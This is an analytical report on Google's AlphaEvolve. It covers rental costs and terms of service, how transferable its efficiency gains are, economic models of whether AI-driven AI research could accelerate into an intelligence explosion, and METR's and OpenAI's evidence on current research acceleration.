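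### Renting the search

Google described AlphaEvolve's method in its 2025 white paper, and anyone can download a free imitation. Companies can also rent AlphaEvolve itself from Google Cloud, but they have to design and build the evaluator, which scores the candidates that Gemini writes. A small program on the customer's own machine, called the runner, downloads each candidate for scoring and sends the scores back to Google.

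A search on the version of AlphaEvolve that Google Cloud rents out can have up to 30 candidates in progress and last up to seven days, according to Google Cloud. That allows about 30,000 tests if each takes ten minutes, but only about 270 with a simulator as slow as Google's digital twin of Borg, which can take 18 hours per result. Google Cloud recommends stopping any test after 30 minutes, so the rented version is better suited to kernels and other quick tests than to scheduling a whole fleet. A company with a slow simulator could run one of the free versions and set its own limits.

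Google charges for each candidate the service generates, but its tutorial gives no price. For a rough estimate, we can use the published costs of CodeEvolve, one of the free imitations. About 400 calls to Gemini 2.5 cost $35, or roughly 9 cents each, so 6,000 candidates would cost about $525. Testing them could easily cost more. If each test took an hour on a GPU that rents for $2 an hour, the tests would cost $12,000.

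Customers get AlphaEvolve through Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI platform for businesses. eWeek's *Google Targets AI Sticker Shock* reports that companies can now use it with no upfront commitment and pay for the tokens, memory, computing and storage they use. The price of running AlphaEvolve's search is unlikely to deter a serious AI developer.

### Why AI rivals may not be allowed to use it

Google's service terms are a bigger obstacle. As of mid-2026, Google Cloud forbids customers from using its AI services, or their output, to develop "a similar or competing product or service." Customers also may not use the output to create or improve models similar to Google's. Google can immediately suspend a customer it suspects of breaking the first rule.

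These terms almost certainly cover AlphaEvolve, because Google Cloud applies its generative AI terms to any generative feature on general sale. Google's list of changes through 29 July shows no later revision to the restrictions, so they were apparently in force when AlphaEvolve went on general sale that month. The exception for customers of Google's model-building platform who don't use a Google model doesn't apply, because AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud runs only on Gemini.

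A developer of a rival chatbot would therefore take a legal risk by using AlphaEvolve to speed up its training kernels. It is less clear how far the rules reach beyond direct competitors. An example in Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve* tunes the settings for training Gemma, an open-weight Google language model, to call software functions, so Google evidently allows some work on language models. Most companies outside the AI industry probably face little legal risk.

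A rival might avoid the service even without these rules, because it would have to send Google the code it wanted to improve, and the service stores the full source code and scores of every candidate. Google promises not to train models on customers' data without permission, and it claims no ownership of new intellectual property in the output. But it warns that its generative services may give several customers the same or similar results, so a customer can't count on being the only one with a new algorithm.

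### Strong models are widely available

Rivals don't need Gemini for this kind of search. Meta's KernelEvolve can use models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and CodeEvolve matched or beat three of AlphaEvolve's mathematical results with a model anyone can download.

Google had deployed the scheduling rule by the spring of 2024, so the language models that found it were built before then. Today's models are far better at writing code, so a rival with a good simulator could probably use any of several to find a rule of similar quality. The company with the best model may still have an advantage on harder problems, such as the compiler rule that only a newer Gemini model could improve.

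Google soon makes its newer models available to customers. Google Cloud has changed AlphaEvolve's default model three times since June 2026, moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to a Gemini 4 model by late October. Google's own engineers may have access to unreleased models, but the company has not said how much these improve AlphaEvolve's results.

### Building a trustworthy evaluator

How hard an evaluator is to build depends on the problem. For the Gemini kernel, Google needed TPUs and matrix shapes from real workloads. Another developer can buy or rent accelerators and record the shapes from its own training runs. It needs engineers who can time a kernel accurately, but it doesn't need Google's data, because Google's shapes wouldn't be the right ones for another developer's models.

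Scheduling is harder to test because it requires a simulator of the whole fleet. A company can build one from detailed records of its own jobs and machines. If it hasn't kept those records, it will have to start collecting them and may need to wait months to capture seasonal changes or the launch of a large new service.

Errors in a simulator can also spoil the search. Pebble, an AI company, used AlphaEvolve to improve an NVIDIA tool that predicts how fast GPUs will serve a model. In a statement published by Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, Pebble says the tool applied a correction factor of 0.8 to every workload, and that the settings it recommended drifted away from the best ones. AlphaEvolve found formulas that reduced the prediction error by 56%. A search using the original tool as its evaluator would have reproduced the tool's errors.

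Pebble's work also suggests that AI can help build the evaluator. The chemical company BASF says that its attempts to build a digital twin of its supply network with conventional models all failed, and that AlphaEvolve then produced an accurate one from data in the company's systems. If that works for data centers too, competitors will find it easier to write a simulator, but they will still need records of real outcomes to compare its predictions with.

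People still have to decide whether a test measures the right thing. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, says its engineers "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision" when they use AlphaEvolve.

### Why a published rule may be worthless elsewhere

Anyone can copy Google's scheduling formula from the white paper in a few minutes, but it may not help another company and could even make its packing worse. The formula mainly reduces stranding, which helps only if jobs need CPUs and memory in different proportions.

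Suppose a company has two empty machines, each with 16 CPUs and 64 GB of memory, and all its jobs need 4 GB per CPU. Two jobs arrive that need 4 CPUs each, then one that needs 16.

| Rule | First small job | Second small job | Large job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's formula | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Doesn't fit |
| Best fit | Machine 1 | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |

The part of the formula that balances CPUs and memory gives both machines the same score, because neither resource can run out before the other. The rest of the formula favors the machine with more room, so the second job goes to the empty machine and leaves no space for the large job. The older best-fit rule fits all three jobs.

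Few real companies have jobs this uniform, but the example shows why using the formula doesn't guarantee a 0.7% gain. The gain also depends on the rule the formula replaces, which Google hasn't published, and on control of the scheduler. A developer that rents virtual machines can choose how to pack its own jobs into them, but the cloud provider decides which physical machines they run on and keeps any saving from better packing.

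The tiling rule would be even harder to reuse because it suits one private kernel on Google's chips. A developer that trains on NVIDIA GPUs would have to search for its own rule.

A compiler rule can spread much more easily. Magellan's inlining rule works in LLVM, which companies worldwide use. If LLVM's maintainers adopted it, developers could get smaller programs by updating their compiler, without a search, a simulator or a large fleet. The average size reduction of 8.79% comes from Google's own programs, so it could be much larger or smaller elsewhere. In either case, a rule that everyone can install would do little to increase Google's lead.

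### How much is 0.7% worth?

A given percentage improvement is worth more on a larger fleet, but finding it costs about the same. A search tests the same number of candidates whether the winning rule will run on a thousand machines or a million. In the table, the search, the simulator and the engineers' time cost a hypothetical $2 million in total, and the company can use all the capacity it recovers.

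| Yearly cost of the fleet | Yearly value of 0.7% | First-year result after project costs |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $0.7 million | $1.3 million loss |
| $1 billion | $7 million | $5 million gain |
| $10 billion | $70 million | $68 million gain |

At these prices, a company needs a fleet that costs about $286 million a year to break even in the first year. The company with the $100 million fleet would need a gain of 2% to do so. Otherwise, it would break even in about three years if the rule kept working that long.

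Fortune reported in October 2026 that Alphabet planned up to $205 billion in capital spending for 2026, so Google's fleet almost certainly costs far more to own and run than the largest one in the table. Taking 0.7% of that figure would not give the saving, because much of the money goes to buildings and accelerators, while the scheduling rule balances only CPUs and memory.

A large fleet also makes a small gain easier to confirm. Suppose a company can measure the effect of a new rule in one cluster to within 2.5 percentage points. With only that cluster, it can't distinguish a gain of 0.7% from no gain. If it measures 100 clusters and their errors are independent, the uncertainty in the average falls to about 0.25 points, which is small enough to detect the gain. A smaller company might deploy a rule that makes its fleet slightly worse without ever detecting the loss.

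Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also have very large fleets and their own workloads to record and test, so Google's scale is more of an advantage over start-ups and universities than over these companies. The difference between Google and its largest rivals probably depends more on how many layers of the infrastructure each one controls, because a company that buys its chips and rents its machines can't change the chips' circuits or the data center's scheduler.

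### What Google's customers report

The published results from outside Google are statements that Google selected from companies that use AlphaEvolve. They show that the method can work on other companies' problems, but not how often it fails.

Klarna, a payments company, used AlphaEvolve on one of its largest pipelines for training machine-learning models. Its engineers report in Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius that the search tried nearly 6,000 candidates over three weeks, doubling the pipeline's throughput and improving the model's quality. Doubling throughput halves the time needed for the same training, whereas Google cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

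However, Klarna's search had much more freedom than Google's. Google changed only how one kernel divided its work, while Klarna reports "deep architectural rewrites" to its training system. Klarna doesn't describe the original code or say how much a skilled engineer could have improved it in the same three weeks.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran AlphaEvolve with Frontier, a supercomputer that uses AMD GPUs. Gemini wrote kernels in Google's cloud, and Frontier compiled, ran and timed them. The kernels mix high- and low-precision numbers to save time and memory, so the evaluator also had to check that the answers stayed accurate enough. Oak Ridge gives no speedup figure and calls the work "an encouraging first step," but the work shows that AlphaEvolve can optimize code for chips that Google neither designs nor owns, as long as the customer has them for testing.

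Other companies report gains of very different sizes. The figure for Schrödinger comes from the May 2026 report by Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve team.

| Company | What it improved | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Kinaxis | Supply-chain forecasting and planning | Over 22% better on key accuracy measures, with over 90% less running time |
| Schrödinger | Models of the forces between atoms | About 4 times as fast in training and use |
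| JetBrains | Software for programmers | 15–20% better performance |
| FM Logistic | Warehouse routes | 10.4% more efficient |
| Coolblue | Sales forecasts for the next 28 days | Over 5% less error after 200 rounds |

Kinaxis measured its gains in early tests on benchmark data, which may be easier than live work. FM Logistic says its routes were already highly optimized, and its 10.4% gain saves more than 15,000 kilometers a year. If the 10.4% refers to distance, the original routes totaled about 144,000 kilometers a year, so even a large percentage gain saves a modest distance.

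### Poorly tuned code has more to gain

Google's engineers had worked on its scheduler and kernels for years before AlphaEvolve changed them, so there was less left to improve. A developer with fewer performance experts may see much larger percentage gains and could close part of the gap with Google.

Suppose Google's code runs at 80% of the speed its hardware allows, and a rival's code runs at 40% on identical hardware. If a search brings both to 90%, Google's code becomes 12.5% faster, the rival's becomes 125% faster, and Google loses its lead. If the rival has a weaker evaluator and reaches only 70%, its code still becomes 75% faster, and Google's lead shrinks from 100% to about 29%.

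The rival might have achieved much of the same gain by installing a better public library or hiring an experienced engineer. The search is most valuable to developers who can't easily do either, for example because their chip is too new to have good libraries. But a larger percentage gain can still save less money. Doubling the speed of a training pipeline that costs $2 million a year saves $1 million, while 0.7% of a $10 billion fleet is worth $70 million.

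## Could such gains build on one another?

In principle, AlphaEvolve and Gemini can keep improving each other in a loop:

1. Google trains a better Gemini model.
2. With that model, AlphaEvolve finds better programs.
3. Those programs cut the cost of training or free engineers for other work.
4. Google puts the savings into the next Gemini model.

In 2025, Novikov and colleagues called the gains "moderate" and said the feedback loop took months. They expected more discoveries as people came to see the value of writing good evaluators, since each new evaluator gives AlphaEvolve another problem to work on.

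The tiling rule's 1% reduction in Gemini's training time remains a one-time gain unless the time saved leads to a Gemini model that helps AlphaEvolve find something it would otherwise have missed or found later.

### Three ways for a gain to feed back

Some of AlphaEvolve's results save computing capacity, which Google can use for a larger training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. At that rate, a 1% saving in training compute, put back into training, adds about 0.065 points. That is about a fifteenth of the one-point gain from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8.

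Better chips also add capacity, but more slowly. In 张's account of the Sequoia interview, Amin Vahdat said Google already uses Gemini to help design hardware for later versions of Gemini. Google works on five or six generations of TPU at once, and for those still in design it tries to predict what AI models will need in three or four years. An improvement that AlphaEvolve makes at that stage may not affect a training run for years.

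AlphaEvolve also saves engineers' time, which could matter more than the capacity it saves. Suppose tuning kernels takes 5% of a laboratory's research time and AlphaEvolve reduces this to almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If each input contributes in proportion to its cost, the freed time raises total research effort by about 1.7%. Google would get this benefit again with each new chip.

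Google could use the thousands of scored edits from each AlphaEvolve search to train the next Gemini model to propose successful edits straight away, a technique called distillation. AlphaEvolve would then start each search with better ideas. Novikov and colleagues called this a "natural next step" that would probably improve the next version of AlphaEvolve, but did not report having done it.

Distillation has no obvious limit, because a model that learns general lessons about fast code can apply them to many programs. But the lessons might not extend much beyond code. Cunningham and colleagues show that AI could get better and better at improving algorithms without a similar acceleration in the broader abilities that most of the economy needs.

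### Adding up the gains

Even a company that doubles its computing capacity only once a year adds 0.7%, the share AlphaEvolve recovered, in under four days. This comparison slightly understates AlphaEvolve's value, because the company has to pay for new machines but gets the recovered capacity almost free.

Small gains can still add up. Ten independent gains of 1% give a total gain of about 10.5%, since 1.01¹⁰ ≈ 1.105. That total grows only as long as people keep finding new improvements, because the first nine don't make the tenth larger or quicker to find.

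In a feedback loop, each gain helps produce the next. Let *g* be the first gain, and suppose each later gain is *k* times the one before. The total is *g* + *gk* + *gk*² + …, which equals *g*/(1 − *k*) if *k* is less than 1. With *k* = 0.5, a first gain of 1% is followed by gains of 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, and the total never exceeds 2%.

| *k* | Second gain | Total after ten gains | Final total |
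|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 6.5% | 10% |
| 1 | 1% | 10% | No limit |
| 1.1 | 1.1% | 15.9% | No limit |

The table simply adds the percentages. At *k* = 1, the loop yields another 1% every time. If *k* is above 1, each gain is larger than the last until something lowers *k*.

The length of each round also matters. If a round takes six months, ten rounds take five years, and even *k* = 1.1 yields only about 16% in total. With *k* = 2, the eighth gain would be 128%, after four years. A loop that starts from 1% could therefore be self-sustaining and still make little visible difference for years.

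### Why the loop is probably weak so far

Google has not published enough to calculate *k* for AlphaEvolve, but Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate for AI research in general. They ask when progress would keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score, and they assume that 1% more research effort eventually yields about 1% more efficiency. For progress to keep accelerating, those 0.065 points must therefore raise research effort by 1%, or about 15% per point.

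Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9% per point. They based this on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and spread that gain over the 16 points between an early 2025 model and Claude Opus 4.8. At 9%, *k* is about 0.6, and a 1% gain eventually grows to about 2.5%. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their productivity gain, which would make *k* lower. But they also think that recent models add more per point than earlier ones did, so *k* is probably rising.

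For AlphaEvolve's published results, *k* is probably lower than for AI research as a whole, because each result improves one part of a larger system. Gemini's kernel, for example, probably accounted for only about 5.3% of training time, so repeated speedups could never save more than that.

Well-tuned code also has little room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a kernel already running at half the speed its chip allows can only double in speed. They expect AI to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates while AI improves the parts it is good at, then slows once the other parts account for most of the cost.

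*k* could rise if Google writes evaluators for new problems before the old ones run out, or if a better model succeeds where an older one stalled. The compiler search in which Gemini 3 Pro started from an older model's rule is the clearest published case of one AlphaEvolve search building on another, though the gain was only 0.61%.

### The growth that Google needs

To meet Vahdat's target of doubling serving capacity about every six months, with half of the growth from software, Google has to double the output of the same machines every year through software. That would take about 70 separate gains of 1%, or more than one a week, and each would have to apply to the whole serving system, not just one kernel.

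Demand may be growing even faster. Shah (2026) reports in *Q&A* that Google's data centers were processing seven times as many tokens as a year earlier, which implies a doubling about every 4.3 months. In the same interview, Mark Lohmeyer, who runs Google's AI and computing business, said that the latest platforms do the same work for almost half the cost. One new platform contributes nearly as much as those 70 small gains combined.

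AlphaEvolve's known results account for only a small part of this growth. The scheduling rule balances CPUs and memory, and the tiling rule speeds up training. Google hasn't clearly reported using the faster attention code to serve models. Most of the software gains Vahdat described must come from elsewhere, including changes to the models themselves.

Even so, small percentages are worth having at this scale. Venkat Somala and Josh You report in *Our latest work*, a page of findings from the AI-trends research organization Epoch AI, that the chipmaker Broadcom's TPU shipments reached the equivalent of 2 million NVIDIA H100s in the third quarter of 2026. One percent of that is 20,000 H100s. But the computing power of these shipments had doubled in a single quarter, an increase of 1 million H100 equivalents, which is 50 times that one percent.

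Savings can also build on one another through revenue, since a company with cheaper or better models can earn more and buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate loop from the software one. It can keep AI progress accelerating even when the software loop is too weak to do so alone, but it moves more slowly because chips and data centers take time to build.

### When would automated research accelerate?

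So far, people still do much of the research that improves AI. Economists have a standard model for what might happen if AI did all of it. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies the model to software, using an equation from the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI software, *R* is research effort and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once. It is 1 if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and lower if they get in one another's way. The exponent *β* measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as software improves. If *β* is 1, the same researchers make progress half as fast each time efficiency doubles.

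Now suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* is proportional to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*), which increases with *A* only if *λ* is greater than *β*. Researchers usually state this condition as a ratio, *r* = *λ*/*β*, known as the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. In effect, *r* is the value of *k* once AI does all the research.

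An intelligence explosion is an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, assuming the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by about 1.31, so each takes about 76% as long as the one before. The table compares this example with two others that start at the same speed and have *β* = 1.

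| *r* | Ninth doubling takes | All nine doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | About 2 weeks | 17 months |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 40.5 months |
| 0.83 | 11.5 months | 68 months |

In the first case, progress is more than ten times as fast after 17 months, so what used to take a year takes about five weeks. With *r* at 0.83, efficiency still improves 512-fold, but this takes more than five and a half years, and each step takes longer than the last. A fairly small difference in *r* therefore determines whether progress accelerates explosively or gradually slows.

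### Estimates of the returns to research

Epoch AI has its best data for Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure the effect of each change. The researchers converted improvements in playing strength into equivalent savings in computing time, and measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran. The evidence for AI itself is much thinner. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) counted published papers in three fields of AI and compared them with average rates of progress. They made a separate estimate from OpenAI's staff and computing budget.

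| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 0.32 | Epoch AI's own calculation gives about 0.25 |
| Stockfish | 0.83 | Standard error of 0.15 |
| Computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models | 1.2 to 1.9 | Two of the three 90% intervals include values below 1 |
| OpenAI, 2022–2025 | About 0.96 | Ho and Whitfill give no interval |

The result for language models is the most favorable to an explosion, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The widest interval for the other fields runs from 0.38 to 2.71, which is compatible with either a rapid slowdown or a very fast acceleration. Epoch AI's estimates for two kinds of mathematical software, SAT solvers and linear programming, were both above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin.

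In the OpenAI estimate, Ho and Whitfill calculate that software efficiency grew by 1.1 a year on a logarithmic scale, where 0.69 is a doubling. On the same scale, computing grew by 1.3 and staff by 0.85. They give computing two-thirds of the weight because they think it takes about two-thirds of research spending, so total research effort grew by about 1.15. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives 0.96. A modest error in any of these inputs would move the result across the threshold.

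Part of the difficulty is that research labor, hardware and software all improved together, so the totals can't show how much of the software progress came from labor and how much from hardware. In *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that algorithms became three to four times as efficient each year while research labor grew 1.6-fold and hardware fourfold. If labor caused all of the efficiency gains, *r* would be between about 2.3 and 3. If hardware caused them all, extra labor alone would achieve almost nothing.

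Chan and colleagues give reasons why estimates of *r* could be too high or too low. Some inventions reach their full benefit only in very large models, so estimates from years of rapid growth in computing are probably too high for a period when computing isn't growing. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. They also treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary researchers, though one brilliant researcher may find what many average ones can't.

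Ho and Whitfill raise a more basic doubt about the equation. Economists designed it for economies that grow by a few percent a year, and it puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. It predicts that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress immediately, even though experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper from the research organization Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) model returns that fall as software approaches the best efficiency physically possible, so any acceleration eventually ends. How far it goes depends on how much room for improvement remains. Davidson and Houlden draw heavily on Epoch AI's 2024 estimates, as does an earlier Forethought paper that describes an explosion as plausible, so the two organizations' views are not independent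 evidence about *r*.

These figures make it reasonable to take acceleration under full automation seriously, but they are too uncertain to support a prediction. They also have little bearing on AlphaEvolve as it works now, since people still choose its problems and write its tests.

### Can cheap research labor replace scarce chips?

In the model so far, progress depends only on the number of researchers. But AI researchers also need chips for experiments, and a company can't copy chips as it copies software. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could already run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers if expert-level AI cost no more to run than current models. Those researchers would all compete for the same chips.

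Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied whether computing and labor can replace each other in AI research, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If companies use much more computing per employee when computing gets cheaper, the two are substitutes, and more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If companies keep the two in nearly fixed proportions, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds back research.

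Economists measure how easily computing can replace labor with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, the percentage by which the ratio of computing to labor rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. Values above 1 indicate substitutes, and values below 1 indicate complements. Whitfill and Wu got opposite results from the same data, depending on how they counted computing.

| What researchers need | *σ* | Standard error | Meaning |
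|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of any kind | 2.58 | 0.34 | Labor can replace much of it |
| Experiments nearly as large as leading models | −0.10 | 0.18 | Labor can replace almost none of it |

A negative value is impossible in their model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The two estimates differ because leading models grew so quickly. A single calculation became much cheaper relative to wages, while an experiment close to the size of the latest model became more expensive.

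Under the first answer, acceleration depends on whether *r* exceeds 1, as before. Under the second, acceleration would happen only if new ideas became easier to find as software improved. In that case, human researchers alone could set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Both answers are uncertain. For lack of better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

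The answer may also lie between the extremes. If labor and computing substitute for each other somewhat more easily than complements do, with *σ* = 1, Ho and Whitfill calculate that holding computing fixed cuts *r* to a third of its estimated value, so even their highest estimate, 1.9, would fall to about 0.6. With slightly weaker substitution, *σ* = 0.83, there is a hard but high ceiling on the speedup. Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, calculates that unlimited AI labor would then make software progress about 30 times as fast. If labor and computing start with equal weight in the same formula and *σ* is 0.5, unlimited labor only doubles the pace.

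Those who expect acceleration can argue that better researchers waste fewer experiments. Such researchers may predict the outcome of a large training run from small ones, find mistakes before using any chips, or work on ideas that need little computing. If an experiment a thousandth of the usual size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand times as many. The amount of computing per researcher has also changed enormously over the past decade, and a shortage of computing or researchers has not yet stopped progress.

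Skeptics can reply that a fixed improvement in forecasting helps only once. As models keep growing, researchers have to extrapolate further from small experiments, and the benefits of some ideas appear only in large models. Efficiency gains also don't remove the shortage of computing power for large experiments. Suppose a company has enough chips to train one leading model and run ten experiments of the same size. If an improvement cuts the computing power needed for all training by 1% and the company uses the savings to make its next model 1% larger, it can still run only ten experiments of the new model's size.

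### Easy tests and low ceilings

Whitfill and Wu give AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in training time as an example of AI speeding up AI research. The example fits the first half of the argument for acceleration well, because Google saved skilled labor without training Gemini for each test. For this kind of problem, cheap AI labor and a modest number of chips can do the work of scarce engineers.

But problems whose solutions can be tested this easily often offer only limited gains. AlphaEvolve can time a kernel quickly because the kernel is a small, separate part of training, which is also why a faster kernel saves so little overall. Better training methods and model designs can achieve much more. According to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700.

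Testing a new model design usually means training models, and the results may change with model size. A shortage of chips would hinder this kind of research most, and AlphaEvolve's infrastructure results provide almost no evidence about it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with problems whose solutions take few resources to check, such as running models efficiently, than with designing new architectures.

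Cheaper inference may also contribute to the feedback loop more directly than cheaper training. Chan and colleagues note that cheaper inference lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, whereas the effect of cheaper training on research is harder to predict. OpenAI's reported 20% cut in serving costs would let it run 25% more AI researchers for the same money.

Google could measure the strength of its own loop by running AlphaEvolve with each new Gemini model on the same kernels, with the same starting code and computing budget. Larger gains with each successive model would be evidence that better models make the search more productive. To estimate *k*, Google would also need to know how much of each model's improvement came from AlphaEvolve's earlier savings. It has published only one speedup for the Gemini kernel, and no later result to compare it with.

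## Is automated work already speeding up AI development?

Automated work is probably already speeding up AI development at Anthropic. METR, an outside evaluator, estimates that Anthropic's models have recently improved about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI helps with the research. OpenAI has published data showing an even sharper change in one measure of its models, though the cause is less clear. Neither dataset covers Google, and infrastructure tuning like AlphaEvolve's probably explains only a small part of either change.

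### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that tests the abilities and risks of AI models. It worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). It interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic also showed METR its forecasts for a future model (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR worked from records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

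METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compares how fast scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. It also includes models that Anthropic never released, dated from when most employees could use them. Including them matters because a model can help with research inside the company months before the public hears of it.

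| Way of estimating | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main AECI estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's other ways of analyzing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR gives two possible explanations for the figure of 1.4. One is that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. The other is that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

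The shape of the trend is also debatable, because a single jump can look like a faster trend. In spring 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a new class of model that scored unusually well. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and a new slope after it. The new slope was still 1.63 times the old one. A jump alone does not fit the data, because later unreleased models continued to improve quickly.

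AECI covers well-specified tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. METR warns that progress may be slower on messier work, and that Anthropic's models already score close to the maximum on a growing number of the benchmarks. AlphaEvolve is also biased toward tasks that can be scored automatically, so neither source provides much evidence about messier work.

### Why METR credits AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's models are now improving at an estimated 1.9 times the old rate, they would be improving at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

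Part of the reasoning is ruling out other causes. More training compute usually makes better models, but Chan and Huamani (2026) report for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR "confidently" ruled out faster growth in compute as the cause of the acceleration. METR thinks factors other than AI probably did contribute when the acceleration began in late 2025.

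METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up other AI developers. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. This material could show which kinds of work AI has accelerated. Without it, readers have to trust METR's judgment on the 80% figure, which METR calls substantially uncertain.

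METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but it also found that AI can't yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. Anthropic's researchers told METR about "signs of life" that suggest this could change soon.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the automation of research is a plausible cause.

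In August 2026, Anthropic said in a public document that AI had sped up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2." The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

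Anthropic wrote in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the company had already met it.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. METR measured well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall capabilities. Also, an estimate that could be 1.3 or 3 is too imprecise to show whether the true figure is slightly above or below 2.

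### What OpenAI's loss data measure

OpenAI's evidence concerns pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, and researchers average this over a large sample. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave the correct token a 50% chance and 0.51 if it gave it a 60% chance. Perplexity is the same quantity on a different scale, so loss is also called log-perplexity.

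*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026), reports the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

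If a model typically gives the correct token a 50% chance, a year at the old rate would raise that to about 51%, and a year at the new rate to about 58%. OpenAI's models now improve as much in about seven weeks as they used to in a year. Standard scaling laws would predict a slowdown, since each further increase in compute normally lowers loss by less.

A sevenfold speedup in reducing loss does not mean that OpenAI's models are becoming more useful seven times as fast. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and published the company's own loss curve in response to OpenAI's. Models with similar loss can differ greatly in ability. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about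 the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

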